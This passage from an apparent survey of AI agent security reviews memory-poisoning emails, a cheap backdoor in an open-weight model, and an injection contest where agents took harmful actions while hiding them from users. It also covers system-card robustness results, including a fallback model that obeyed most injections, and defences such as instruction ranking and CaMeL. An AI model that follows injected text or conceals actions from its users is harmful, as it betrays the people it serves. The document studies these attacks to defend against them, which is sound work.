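P(success) = P(stored) × P(unnoticed | stored) × P(acted on | stored and unnoticed)

The researchers built 108 test cases around a real mail server, with the malicious email arriving among harmless ones. On 56 cases not used to train the attack, it succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and the Sonnet 4.6 model. If the three steps were equally difficult, each would succeed about 96% of the time in the first setup and 89% in the second. The attack also worked on two other agents and a different kind of memory store, and remained effective against defences applied to the input, the model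 and the surrounding system.

The researchers achieved this by training a program to write the emails and testing them on their own stand-in agent. They could do this because most personal agents have a similar design. This weakens a defence that David C recommends, watching the logs for failed attempts, because the failures happen on the attacker's computer and the victim receives only the finished email.

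The test assumes that users neither watch the agent's tool calls nor read its memory files. That seems realistic for most people, especially once an agent has been collecting notes for weeks. Each test case includes a later question chosen to make the agent use the false memory, so the success rate for the last step does not measure how often such a question would come up in ordinary use. No single vendor could fix the problem, since the attack worked on agents and models from several makers.

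Other work from the same month points to the same weakness. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security company's monthly digest, lists an attack that alters an agent's record of its past reasoning rather than its stored facts, and another that made Claude leak information about a user from its memory. It also covers a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, in which hidden text on a web page made the agent rewrite its own settings file and launch software the attacker controlled. The settings file acts as memory here, because a page the agent reads once can determine what it does from then on. Amazon has fixed the flaw.

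### A cheap backdoor and a count of connectors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into a model. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), Katie Paxton-Fear, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, used ten malicious training examples and less than $100 to add one to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The altered model could then execute an attacker's code. A victim would have to download the altered copy from a site such as Hugging Face and run it with permission to execute code. No patch can prevent this, because anyone can publish a modified model.

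flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that an altered model is a different file with a different digital fingerprint, so people who insist on the original release are unaffected. It adds that anyone who holds a model's parameters can inspect them, whereas a customer who reaches a model over the internet cannot tell whether the provider has swapped it. Anthropic's probes, for instance, scored above 99% at detecting backdoors in its own test models, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

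The point about fingerprints is good, but fingerprints do not help people who want a modified version, and many users visit these sites to find one. The detection result is less reassuring, because Anthropic was looking for backdoors in models it had made for that purpose.

The last of the four pieces comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI products. A connector lets a chatbot use another application, for example to search a user's Dropbox or post in Slack. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of them, or 37%, changed after going live. They gained 1,686 new tools, with Dropbox's connector going from 8 tools to 24. 283 connectors began adding their own instructions to the model's context, and another 21 that could previously only read data became able to create,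 edit or delete it.

The figure in the title implies about 6,700 changes in six weeks. PromptArmor itemises about 3,900, or one every 15 minutes, so the title's figure must include other kinds of change. Most of the changes are probably ordinary product development, and none is an attack. They still matter for security because a company may approve a connector that only reads files and find a month later that it can also send email. PromptArmor says that such changes rarely come with a notification or a new request for consent.

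### One flaw or several

According to Adversa AI's summary of Constantin's article, the four attacks share a cause, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Some of the four cases fit that description better than others.

| Case | Private data within reach | Attacker's text in the context | Way out for the data | Likely repair |
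|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | Mail, documents, calendar | No, the task's wording is Anthropic's | Not needed to start a task | Check that a person clicked |
| MemGhost | Inbox and stored notes | Yes, an email | Not needed | Keep strangers' text out of memory, or label its source |
| Backdoored model | Whatever the computer holds | Not necessarily, since the attacker changed the parameters | Depends on the code it runs | Verify where the model came from |
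| Connector changes | Whatever the linked app holds | Possible, through a connector's instructions | Some connectors gained one | Review again after each change |

Connector changes fit Willison's rule most closely, because an update can add a condition that was missing when the company approved the product. MemGhost is a clear case of indirect prompt injection, but it can do harm without stealing anything.

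Manifold also classifies the forged click as indirect prompt injection, because it starts a prompt the user did not choose. That stretches the term, since the prompt is Anthropic's own text and the model handles it as intended. The attack works whichever Claude model the user selects, and Manifold says that one added line of code would stop it. No fix that simple is known for a model that follows instructions in an email. A more similar case is a ChatGPT flaw in Adversa AI's digest, in which a single phishing link could create an agent that had the victim's connectors and needed no approvals. Both are familiar kinds of web vulnerability, made worse by what the agent is allowed to do.

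Adversa AI goes further than Constantin, writing that the entry point in July's attacks was always "content the agent read, not code the attacker ran". This is wrong for the attack on Claude for Chrome, where the attacker's extension is code running in the victim's browser.

The claim of a single flaw does hold at a more general level, because each system gives authority to an input (a click, a note, a model file or a connector's latest description) without establishing where it came from. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) makes this point about the browser extension, which cannot reliably distinguish a user's request from a malicious script's. A buyer would do well to ask how an agent establishes the source of its inputs, but each system needs a different repair, and fixing one would leave the others vulnerable.

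### From demonstration to crime

None of the four pieces documents a victim. Manifold tested its own browser, Zhang and colleagues used test inboxes, Paxton-Fear altered a model herself, and PromptArmor watched real products but found no attacks on them.

The longest record of such attacks is *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which argues that prompt injection has developed into "promptware", a way of delivering malicious software in several steps. In security, a kill chain is the series of stages in an attack, from gaining access to doing damage. The paper reviews 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026 and records which stages each one reached. The earliest cases reached two or three stages. Of the twelve from 2024, five persisted after the first session, three spread to other systems and two reached five stages.

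The paper describes its 36 cases as "incidents and studies". They include Greshake and colleagues' tests on Bing Chat and a demonstration by the security firm Trail of Bits, in which an injection made Copilot insert hidden weaknesses into software. The review is therefore good evidence that longer attacks have become possible as agents gained memory and tools, but weak evidence about crime, because it counts a laboratory experiment and a real theft as one case each. Researchers may also have moved on to elaborate attacks because simple ones no longer attract attention.

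In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to inject instructions into AI agents. This is evidence that criminals are preparing attacks, but not of how often the tools succeed.

Counting hidden instructions on web pages or in a company's email would measure attempted attacks, and could overstate even those. If a security company's filter checked 100 million messages and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would report 10,000 attacks even if there had been none. The company also sells protection against the attacks it counts. Some of the genuine injections would be jokes or researchers' tests, and others would never reach an agent able to carry them out. To confirm harm, an investigator needs the agent's own records showing that it read the instructions and then followed them. Those records usually belong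 to the vendor or the victim.

Adversa AI's digest gives a rough idea of the balance between research and real incidents, although a security company chose the entries. Adversa AI opens by declaring that attacks on agents had stopped being a thought experiment, but it files only two of the twenty items under incidents. One is a news report about the Kiro flaw, which researchers had found. The other is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its closed environment. That was a real intrusion, but no outsider had hijacked the agent with a hidden instruction.

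Confirmed harm from hijacked agents therefore looks rare compared with the number of demonstrations, but there could be more cases than the public record suggests, because users may not notice an attack. EchoLeak hid the source of its instructions from the user, and a MemGhost attack counts as successful only if the user notices nothing.

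## A public contest to hijack AI agents, and the tests built on it

The few confirmed cases of hijacked agents cannot show how easily such attacks succeed, because nobody counts the failed attempts, which a contest can record. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by planting hidden instructions for agents built on 13 language models. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model was hijacked at least occasionally, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

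Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran the contest, called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The British government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, so some of the companies under test helped write the test. To stop participants from favouring a brand, the website hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each person. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to how often attacks on a model succeeded. The ranking therefore probably reflects differences between the models more than the number of people who attacked them.

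### Doing harm and hiding it

The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping, health care or finance; in 15, it worked on software; and in eight, it operated a computer screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario consisted of an ordinary request from a user, a place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action the attacker had to make the agent take. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the same inbox. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

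The user would then miss the deadline without knowing that anything had happened. Most agent products show a record of every tool call, but few people read it to the end. The contest therefore required both that the agent carry out the harmful action and that its final answer give no sign of it. Earlier tests of agents had checked only for the harmful action.

The contest used two judges to check submitted attacks. The first was an ordinary program that compared the agent's tool calls or clicks with the target action. The second was a language model that scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, and passed an attack only if every score was above 7. Attacks had to pass both judges in 32 scenarios. Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model, so some of the 8,648 successful attacks had to pass only one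 judge.

Requiring concealment lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the second judge, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, about 24% of such cases passed the second judge, so the model must have carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. These higher figures are more relevant to a company that is mainly concerned about the harm itself, such as a deleted database, whether or not it is concealed.

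Participants could try an attack, look at the response and ask for a verdict only if it seemed promising. They submitted 67,634 attacks for a verdict, and 12.8% of those succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divided the successes by all attempts, including those never submitted, which gives a rate of 3.2% across the 13 models. The published results cover 37 scenarios, leaving out four from a trial round. At least one attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

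### An upper bound on one kind of attack

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound, because the contest gave attackers help they would rarely have outside it. Participants knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, and could see the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared and which tools the agent had already used. Someone who sends an email to a stranger's assistant has to guess all this. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally screen the model's inputs and outputs.

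The bound applies only to attacks that get a single chance. An agent in the contest answered once, possibly after several tool calls, and the attacker could not follow up on its reply. A real attacker might plant text in several places or try again the next day.

The rates are also averages over everyone who took part, including beginners. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert's success rate would presumably be higher than the average. The rates are an upper bound only in the sense that the conditions favoured the attacker, and a company facing a determined specialist should not treat 0.5% as the worst case.

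For every model, the number of successful attacks rose in a nearly straight line as attempts went on, so participants did not run out of weaknesses to exploit during the contest. The organisers could afford to run each attack only once. When they later repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

The success rate of attacks also varied by type of agent, from 4.8% of attempts on agents with tools to 3.1% on agents using a screen and 2.5% on coding agents. The coding scenarios were the most realistic, since Gray Swan built them from transcripts of real programming sessions. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training had included text similar to these scenarios, in which case the less realistic ones may exaggerate the danger.

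### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the contest, Gray Swan took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on robust models transferred to other models much more often than attacks that had worked on weak ones. The 44 attacks in this set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who wants to find its own model's vulnerabilities would therefore learn most from the few attacks that succeed against the most robust model.

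Some attacks also worked almost unchanged from one job to another. A group of 63 nearly identical texts, all written by one participant, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They presented the conversation as a simulation that the attacker's text controlled. Companies train their models separately, so this shared weakness probably comes from something they all do. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the cause is training models to follow instructions, and conclude that developers also need defences outside the model.

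The researchers identified 27 broad strategies, and the most successful was text that imitated the model's own reasoning. This fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. However, the strategy succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, only slightly above the overall rate of 3.2%, and other language models did most of the sorting into strategies.

### How Anthropic uses the benchmark

Gray Swan regularly holds new contests and turns the results into a benchmark, a fixed set of attacks that it can run on any model. Developers quote the scores in system cards, the documents in which they publish test results for a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It uses a version of the benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they had worked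 on many models.

Anthropic left out every model that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tuned to one model make that model look worse than other models. The figures below are the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

| Model | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
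| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The test conditions do not appear to favour Anthropic, because Gray Swan ran the Claude models without Anthropic's prompt-injection detectors but tested the rivals through their public interfaces, with whatever protection those include. Familiarity with the attacks could still help, since Gray Swan gave each partner company the attacks used on that company's models after the first contest, and the company could train later models to resist that style of attack.

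Gray Swan recorded only five successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%. Even the top of that range is well below the 0.4% for Opus 5, but a small difference between two models with rates this low could easily be due to chance.

### Why 15 attempts gain less than expected

If every attempt had the same independent 0.4% chance of success, Opus 5's failure rate after 15 tries would be 5.8%. Gray Swan measured 4.8%. Rounding could explain much of the difference, since the unrounded chance could be as low as 0.35%, but that would still give a failure rate of 5.1%.

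The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. With n scenarios, and a chance pᵢ of success per attempt in scenario i, the average after k attempts is

P(at least one success) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

This can never exceed the figure for n equally difficult scenarios with the same average, because further successes in a scenario the attacker has already won add nothing. Suppose attacks succeed 4% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is 0.4%, the same as for Opus 5, but after 15 attempts the attacker has won only 4.6% of the time. Fable 5 fits this explanation even better. If all scenarios were equally difficult, its 0.6% would grow to 8.6% after 15 attempts, or at least 7.9% after allowing for rounding, but the measured figure was 6.5%.

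For Fable 5.1, the unrounded rate of 0.07% per attempt implies a 1.0% success rate after 15 attempts, which matches what Gray Swan found. The five successful attacks are too few to show much about clustering within scenarios, but success rates differed by type of agent. After 15 attempts, the attacker had succeeded 4.1% of the time when Fable 5.1 was operating a screen, 0.3% when it was coding and 0.0% when it was using tools. The overall 1.0% therefore understates the risk for customers whose agents click through web forms and overstates it for those whose agents call tools.

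### A stronger attacker

A benchmark only repeats old attacks, but Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, including some that had reported attack success rates of 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) gives a similar reason for building an automated attacker, since the company's latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests. Human testers also could not keep up, so OpenAI trained a model to look for weaknesses that the company could fix before a wide release.

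Anthropic also warns that fixed lists of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and its card includes results from Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning, with some human guidance. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against the newest ones, with 200 attempts at each. Shade is a harder test than a benchmark, but it does not adjust to the new model during the test, so it is a weaker attacker than one that could practise on Fable 5.1 itself.

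The first version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the stronger version's results against models that could reason at length before answering, a setting usually called thinking.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no detectors | Attempts that succeeded, with detectors | Scenarios lost out of 40, without and with detectors |
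|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 and 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 and 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 and 35 |

Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.3% of the time after 15 attempts in the benchmark's coding scenarios, but more than half of all single attempts succeeded in this test. The two tests use different scenarios, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that alone can hardly explain such a large difference.

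Anthropic's injection detectors are probes that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an instruction. They stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Fable 5.1. But they prevented a breach in only two of the 38 scenarios, because Shade had 200 tries at each. Anthropic replies that real attackers seldom know their target and risk detection with every attempt. This is a fair objection to the count of scenarios, but a weaker one to the 12.80% success rate per try, since five independent tries at that rate would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding.

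### The weak model behind the strong one

Every successful attack in this test was against the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. A safety classifier redirects requests from Fable 5.1 to this older model when they look like hacking. It redirected about 64% of the requests in the test, and Opus 4.8 followed the attacker's instructions in nearly nine out of ten of those. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests and never followed the injected instructions.

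These results may overstate how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks. The classifier took away the requests that looked most like hacking, and nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have handled them. The attacker had also trained on older Claude models, which may have made it better suited to attacking Opus 4.8 than Fable 5.1. But attacks did succeed against Opus 5 and Fable 5 on requests that those models answered themselves, so some of the improvement is probably real.

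In any case, users get the whole system, including the fallback. A safeguard meant to deny people help with hacking appears to have made the agent easier for an outsider to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The simplest remedy would be to let a blocked request fail, but a coding agent that stopped at every false alarm would annoy its users.

The benchmark results had not shown this problem. About half of the benchmark's coding runs also went to Opus 4.8, and over the whole benchmark Opus 4.8 failed once in 1,653 runs and Fable 5.1 four times in 5,471, which are practically equal rates. This is the best evidence in the card for testing with new attacks, because Opus 4.8 looked as safe as its successor until somebody tested it with a stronger attacker.

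Comparisons with older system cards need some care because Gray Swan found that several tests it had labelled "without thinking" had run with thinking on, after a change in the default settings of Anthropic's interface. The September card corrects the error.

### Screens and browsers

Shade's attacks on agents that operate a screen succeeded only twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, once through the fallback, and the detectors made no difference. Against Fable 5, 2.5% of attempts had succeeded. The benchmark showed the reverse pattern, with screens as Fable 5.1's weakest area and coding much safer. A ranking of settings by danger therefore depends heavily on who wrote the attacks and which tasks were tested.

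Anthropic tested browser agents with attacks that professional testers had developed against the older Opus 4.7, running them ten times in each of 110 environments. With no detectors, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%), spread over ten environments. Fallbacks were again a large part of the problem, occurring in about 16% of attempts but accounting for 21 of the 29 successes. Attempts succeeded about 12% of the time when a fallback model answered and less than 1% when Fable 5.1 did.

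Anthropic then switched on "auto mode", which supplements the input detectors with a separate classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In this configuration, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, and one succeeded against Fable 5 after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

Zero successes in 1,100 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. More importantly, these were fixed attacks, first written to beat an older model, so the test doesn't show whether a skilled attacker could defeat the detectors and the action classifier together. Using two layers is still sound, because incoming text that looks harmless may lead to an action that looks dangerous. Testing with both layers also matches the product better than the raw test does, because Claude Cowork, the application in which Anthropic ran the browser tests, always uses the detectors.

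### Whether more capable models are more robust

A more capable model might be better at detecting a trick, but it might also be better at following complicated instructions, including an attacker's. GPT-4, for example, was vulnerable to jailbreaks that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not interpret.

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Higher-scoring models tended to be slightly harder to hijack, with a correlation of −0.31. With only 13 models, a correlation that strong would appear about 30% of the time even if the two were unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

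The pattern looked clearer within a single company's range. Opus 4.5, the largest model, failed in 0.5% of attempts, the smaller Sonnet 4.5 in 1.0% and the smallest, Haiku 4.5, in 1.3%. But the more capable models were worse at concealing harmful actions on the attacker's behalf. About 42% of Haiku's harmful actions passed both judges, against 37% for Sonnet and 24% for Opus.

Anthropic's next generation did not follow this order. Sonnet 5 was much more robust than Opus 5 against both versions of Shade in coding, and in the browser test it failed in 0.28% of attempts, compared with 2.09% for Opus 5 and 2.64% for Fable 5.1. Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 explain part of the difference. Against the first version of Shade, 57% of requests to Opus 5 and 95% of those to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8, while none of those to Sonnet 5 did. In the screen tests, Opus 5 was more robust than Sonnet 5, failing in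 0.18% of attempts compared with 2.25%. Fallbacks cannot explain the results of these tests, in which few requests to Fable 5.1 fell back.

Giving a model more time to think has also had mixed effects. Attacks from the contest worked on Kimi K2 35% of the time without thinking and 30% with it. Against Shade's stronger attacks, thinking cut Sonnet 5's failure rate from 40% to 19% but raised Opus 5's from 85% to 91%.

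Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and the way its maker trained it matter more than its general ability, and Anthropic's results support this. Gemini 3 Pro resisted the contest's attacks much better than its predecessor, failing 16% of the time instead of 45%, so a company can improve quickly, though a newer model may have benefited from never facing the contestants. A buyer cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer, and has to look for new test results with each release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the September card, and the figures for Fable 5.1 then described an older model.

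## CaMeL: limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Training strongly affects how easily an attacker can hijack a model, so developers first tried to reduce this weakness through training. Some taught models to rank instructions by their source, and others taught them to treat part of their input purely as data. Both methods make attacks succeed less often, but neither rules out any particular harm. In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced a design called CaMeL. They assumed that an attacker would sometimes fool the model that reads untrusted text, so they used ordinary software to limit what could happen next.

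### Training a model to rank its instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) compared language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The researchers trained a model to rank the developer's system message above the user's messages, and tool results below both. OpenAI's later gpt-oss format has a similar ranking.

A model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would be useless, because it would ignore its users, who rank below developers. A chatbot set up to sell cars should obey a customer who asks it to speak Spanish, but not one who orders it to sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues therefore created two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as it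 would answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting.

This training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% against kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of the training data, including jailbreaks. Describing the ranking in the system message, without the training, was much less effective. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests in two tests designed to provoke such refusals, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep succeeding.

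They had good reason to expect this, because training only shifts the model's probabilities. Training also makes the labels worth attacking. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust privileged labels gives more influence to any text that carries one, so an attacker gains a great deal by forging a label or getting the surrounding software to apply the wrong one. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the ranking to five levels and penalises serious violations more heavily during training, but the ranking is still a learned preference.

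### Marking data apart from instructions

StruQ, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, draws a stricter line. The developer's instruction and the outside data go into separately marked parts of the input, and training teaches the model to ignore every instruction in the data part. SecAlign, a later method from the same group, uses pairs of answers to an input that contains an injection. The good answer carries out the original task and the bad one obeys the attacker. Training raises the ratio

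P(good answer | input) / P(bad answer | input)

As with refusal training, however large the ratio becomes, the bad answer keeps some probability that an attacker can try to raise.

Ignoring all instructions in the data works well for a program that only summarises, but less well for an assistant that has to judge which requests in an inbox it may act on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this with 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply or merely said that a reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should not have replied, but Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in 54% of cases with the false claim and 50% without it. The same model with SecAlign training did worse, replying in 88% and 85% of cases.

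The system message in this test let the assistant act when appropriate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have assumed a simpler situation, in which outside text never justifies an action. On 4,300 injections that were more obvious, neither the original model nor the SecAlign version sent anything. But when the user asked the models to flag suspicious emails, the original flagged 90% of the injections and the SecAlign version 55%. Training the model to disregard outside text seems to have made it worse at reporting what that text contained.

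Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, cite experiments by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers with full knowledge of a defence and ample resources beat most filters and model-level defences more than 90% of the time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that such defences are unlikely to be dependable against powerful attackers. It recommends building a system that stays safe when one of them fails, as engineers have long done with other unreliable components.

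### An address in the meeting notes

CaMeL follows this advice by dividing the agent's work between two language models, an idea Willison published in April 2023. The privileged model receives the user's request but no outside data, and writes a plan as a short computer program. The quarantined model reads outside data but cannot call any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

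Suppose a user writes, "Send the budget to the address in Tuesday's meeting notes." The privileged model might produce this plan:

```
notes   = find_file("meeting notes, Tuesday")
address = extract(notes, "address for the budget")
budget  = find_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

The privileged model writes all four lines before anything opens the notes. When the interpreter reaches the second line, it gives the notes to the quarantined model, which returns Dana's email address. The privileged model never receives the address and refers to it only by a variable name.

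The interpreter attaches a label to each value, listing its sources. A value computed from two others inherits the sources of both:

sources(f(a, b)) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

Security engineers call this information-flow tracking. Dana's address therefore carries the label "meeting notes", even though a language model extracted it. Before the last line runs, the interpreter looks up the policy for sending email. Suppose the company lets an attachment go only to an address the user typed or to someone who already has access to the file. If Dana is on the budget's access list, the email goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

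Suppose a stranger has edited the notes and added an order to forward the whole inbox. The privileged model never reads the order, and the program it wrote doesn't access the inbox. The quarantined model may well follow the order, but it has no tools, so it can at most return the stranger's address instead of Dana's. The policy check then stops the budget from going to that address. In EchoLeak, by contrast, a single model both read an outsider's email and decided what to do with the company's files.

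CaMeL is also less restrictive than David C's rule about dropping privileges. Under that rule, an agent that had read notes a stranger could edit would lose all access to the budget, whereas CaMeL restricts only the values that came from the notes.

### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues had already built AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for such defences, published in 2024. It gives an agent everyday tasks in simulated applications for banking, travel and office chat, and hides an injection in some of the data. It then checks the state of the simulated world to see whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's task or both.

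Ma and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare ten defences on five models. They tested them with the benchmark's own fixed attack, then with an automated attacker that rewrote its text over six rounds and learned only whether earlier versions had worked. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped every fixed attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Another filter, DataFilter, let through 13% of the fixed attacks and 33% of the adaptive ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. When its policies are correct, rewording an attack does not help, because the interpreter checks where a value came from.

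With no attack present, CaMeL also reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models. PIGuard reduced it by between a quarter and a half on every model, so CaMeL must have reduced it by at least a quarter on those four. Progent and ROPE, which also restrict the agent's actions, lowered the completion rate by no more than seven percentage points. Ma and colleagues designed ROPE themselves, so somebody else should repeat that comparison. But ROPE also checks where sensitive values come from, which suggests that CaMeL's losses may be due less to tracking values than to fixing the whole plan in advance.

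CaMeL did worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The benchmark's makers found that with CaMeL no model completed any task, and no attack succeeded either. Ma and colleagues did not repeat the test because CaMeL would have needed extensive new policies for each group of tasks. Any company that wants to use the design would also have to write such policies. *AgentGuardian* (2026) notes that people can inspect the rules in such systems, but that developers may have to add monitoring throughout the agent's software.

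### False data in an honest plan

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted text cannot add a step to the program or change its logic. Its policies also restrict where data may go, but CaMeL does not verify that the data is true.

If a user asks for a summary of a web page, for example, the quarantined model may return a false one. The program can display it without violating any policy because the user asked to see it. The misleading summaries that Greshake and colleagues obtained from Bing Chat would still be possible. Bill payments are harder to protect because the amount and the payee have to come from the bill. A policy that rejected every payee found in a document would block all bills, while one that accepted them would also allow payment of forged bills. A company could keep a list of approved suppliers, but someone would have to maintain it.

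False data can do serious damage without any hidden instruction. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used false data to make browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click where an attacker wanted, and to make three programming agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI) run an attacker's code. They concluded that current agents do not isolate trusted data from untrusted data. If so, the main products had not adopted CaMeL's kind of tracking by July 2026, although the code for both CaMeL and Fides, a similar design from Microsoft, is public.

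### Plans for a screen the planner cannot see

AgentDojo's tools have clear meanings, so a policy can check who will receive an email. An agent that operates a computer through its screen issues commands such as "click at this point", which might close a window or delete a file. CaMeL's planner also cannot see the screen, so it must write its program without knowing where the buttons are or what has popped up.

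Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) solved part of this problem in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* by having the planner write branches for many possible situations. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. The program checks the description for an expected condition, such as a visible cookie banner, and follows the matching branch. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

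Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary jobs in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, and report that it retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance. This figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. With the defence, the agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28%) on a single attempt. The reported 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, also relies on repeated attempts, since it compares the best of three with the undefended score of 24.4%. Counted the same way, the defended score on one attempt was 22.0%. A user would get the higher figures only with a reliable way to tell which attempt had worked.

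The defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one, compared with 29.6 times for the version based on Fides, which calls the planner again at every step with the full history.

Foerster and colleagues also found a new attack, which they call branch steering. Many plans include a step for closing cookie banners, so an attacker can disguise an advertisement as one. The vision model reports the fake banner's position, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site without departing from the plan. The researchers had left out CaMeL's data policies because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. Instead, they compared the screen with the page's code and used a second model as a check, but their attacks got past both defenses. Even so, an attacker could only misuse steps that were already in the plan, so a web page could not add an email step to a shopping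 task that had none.

### Two emails that look the same

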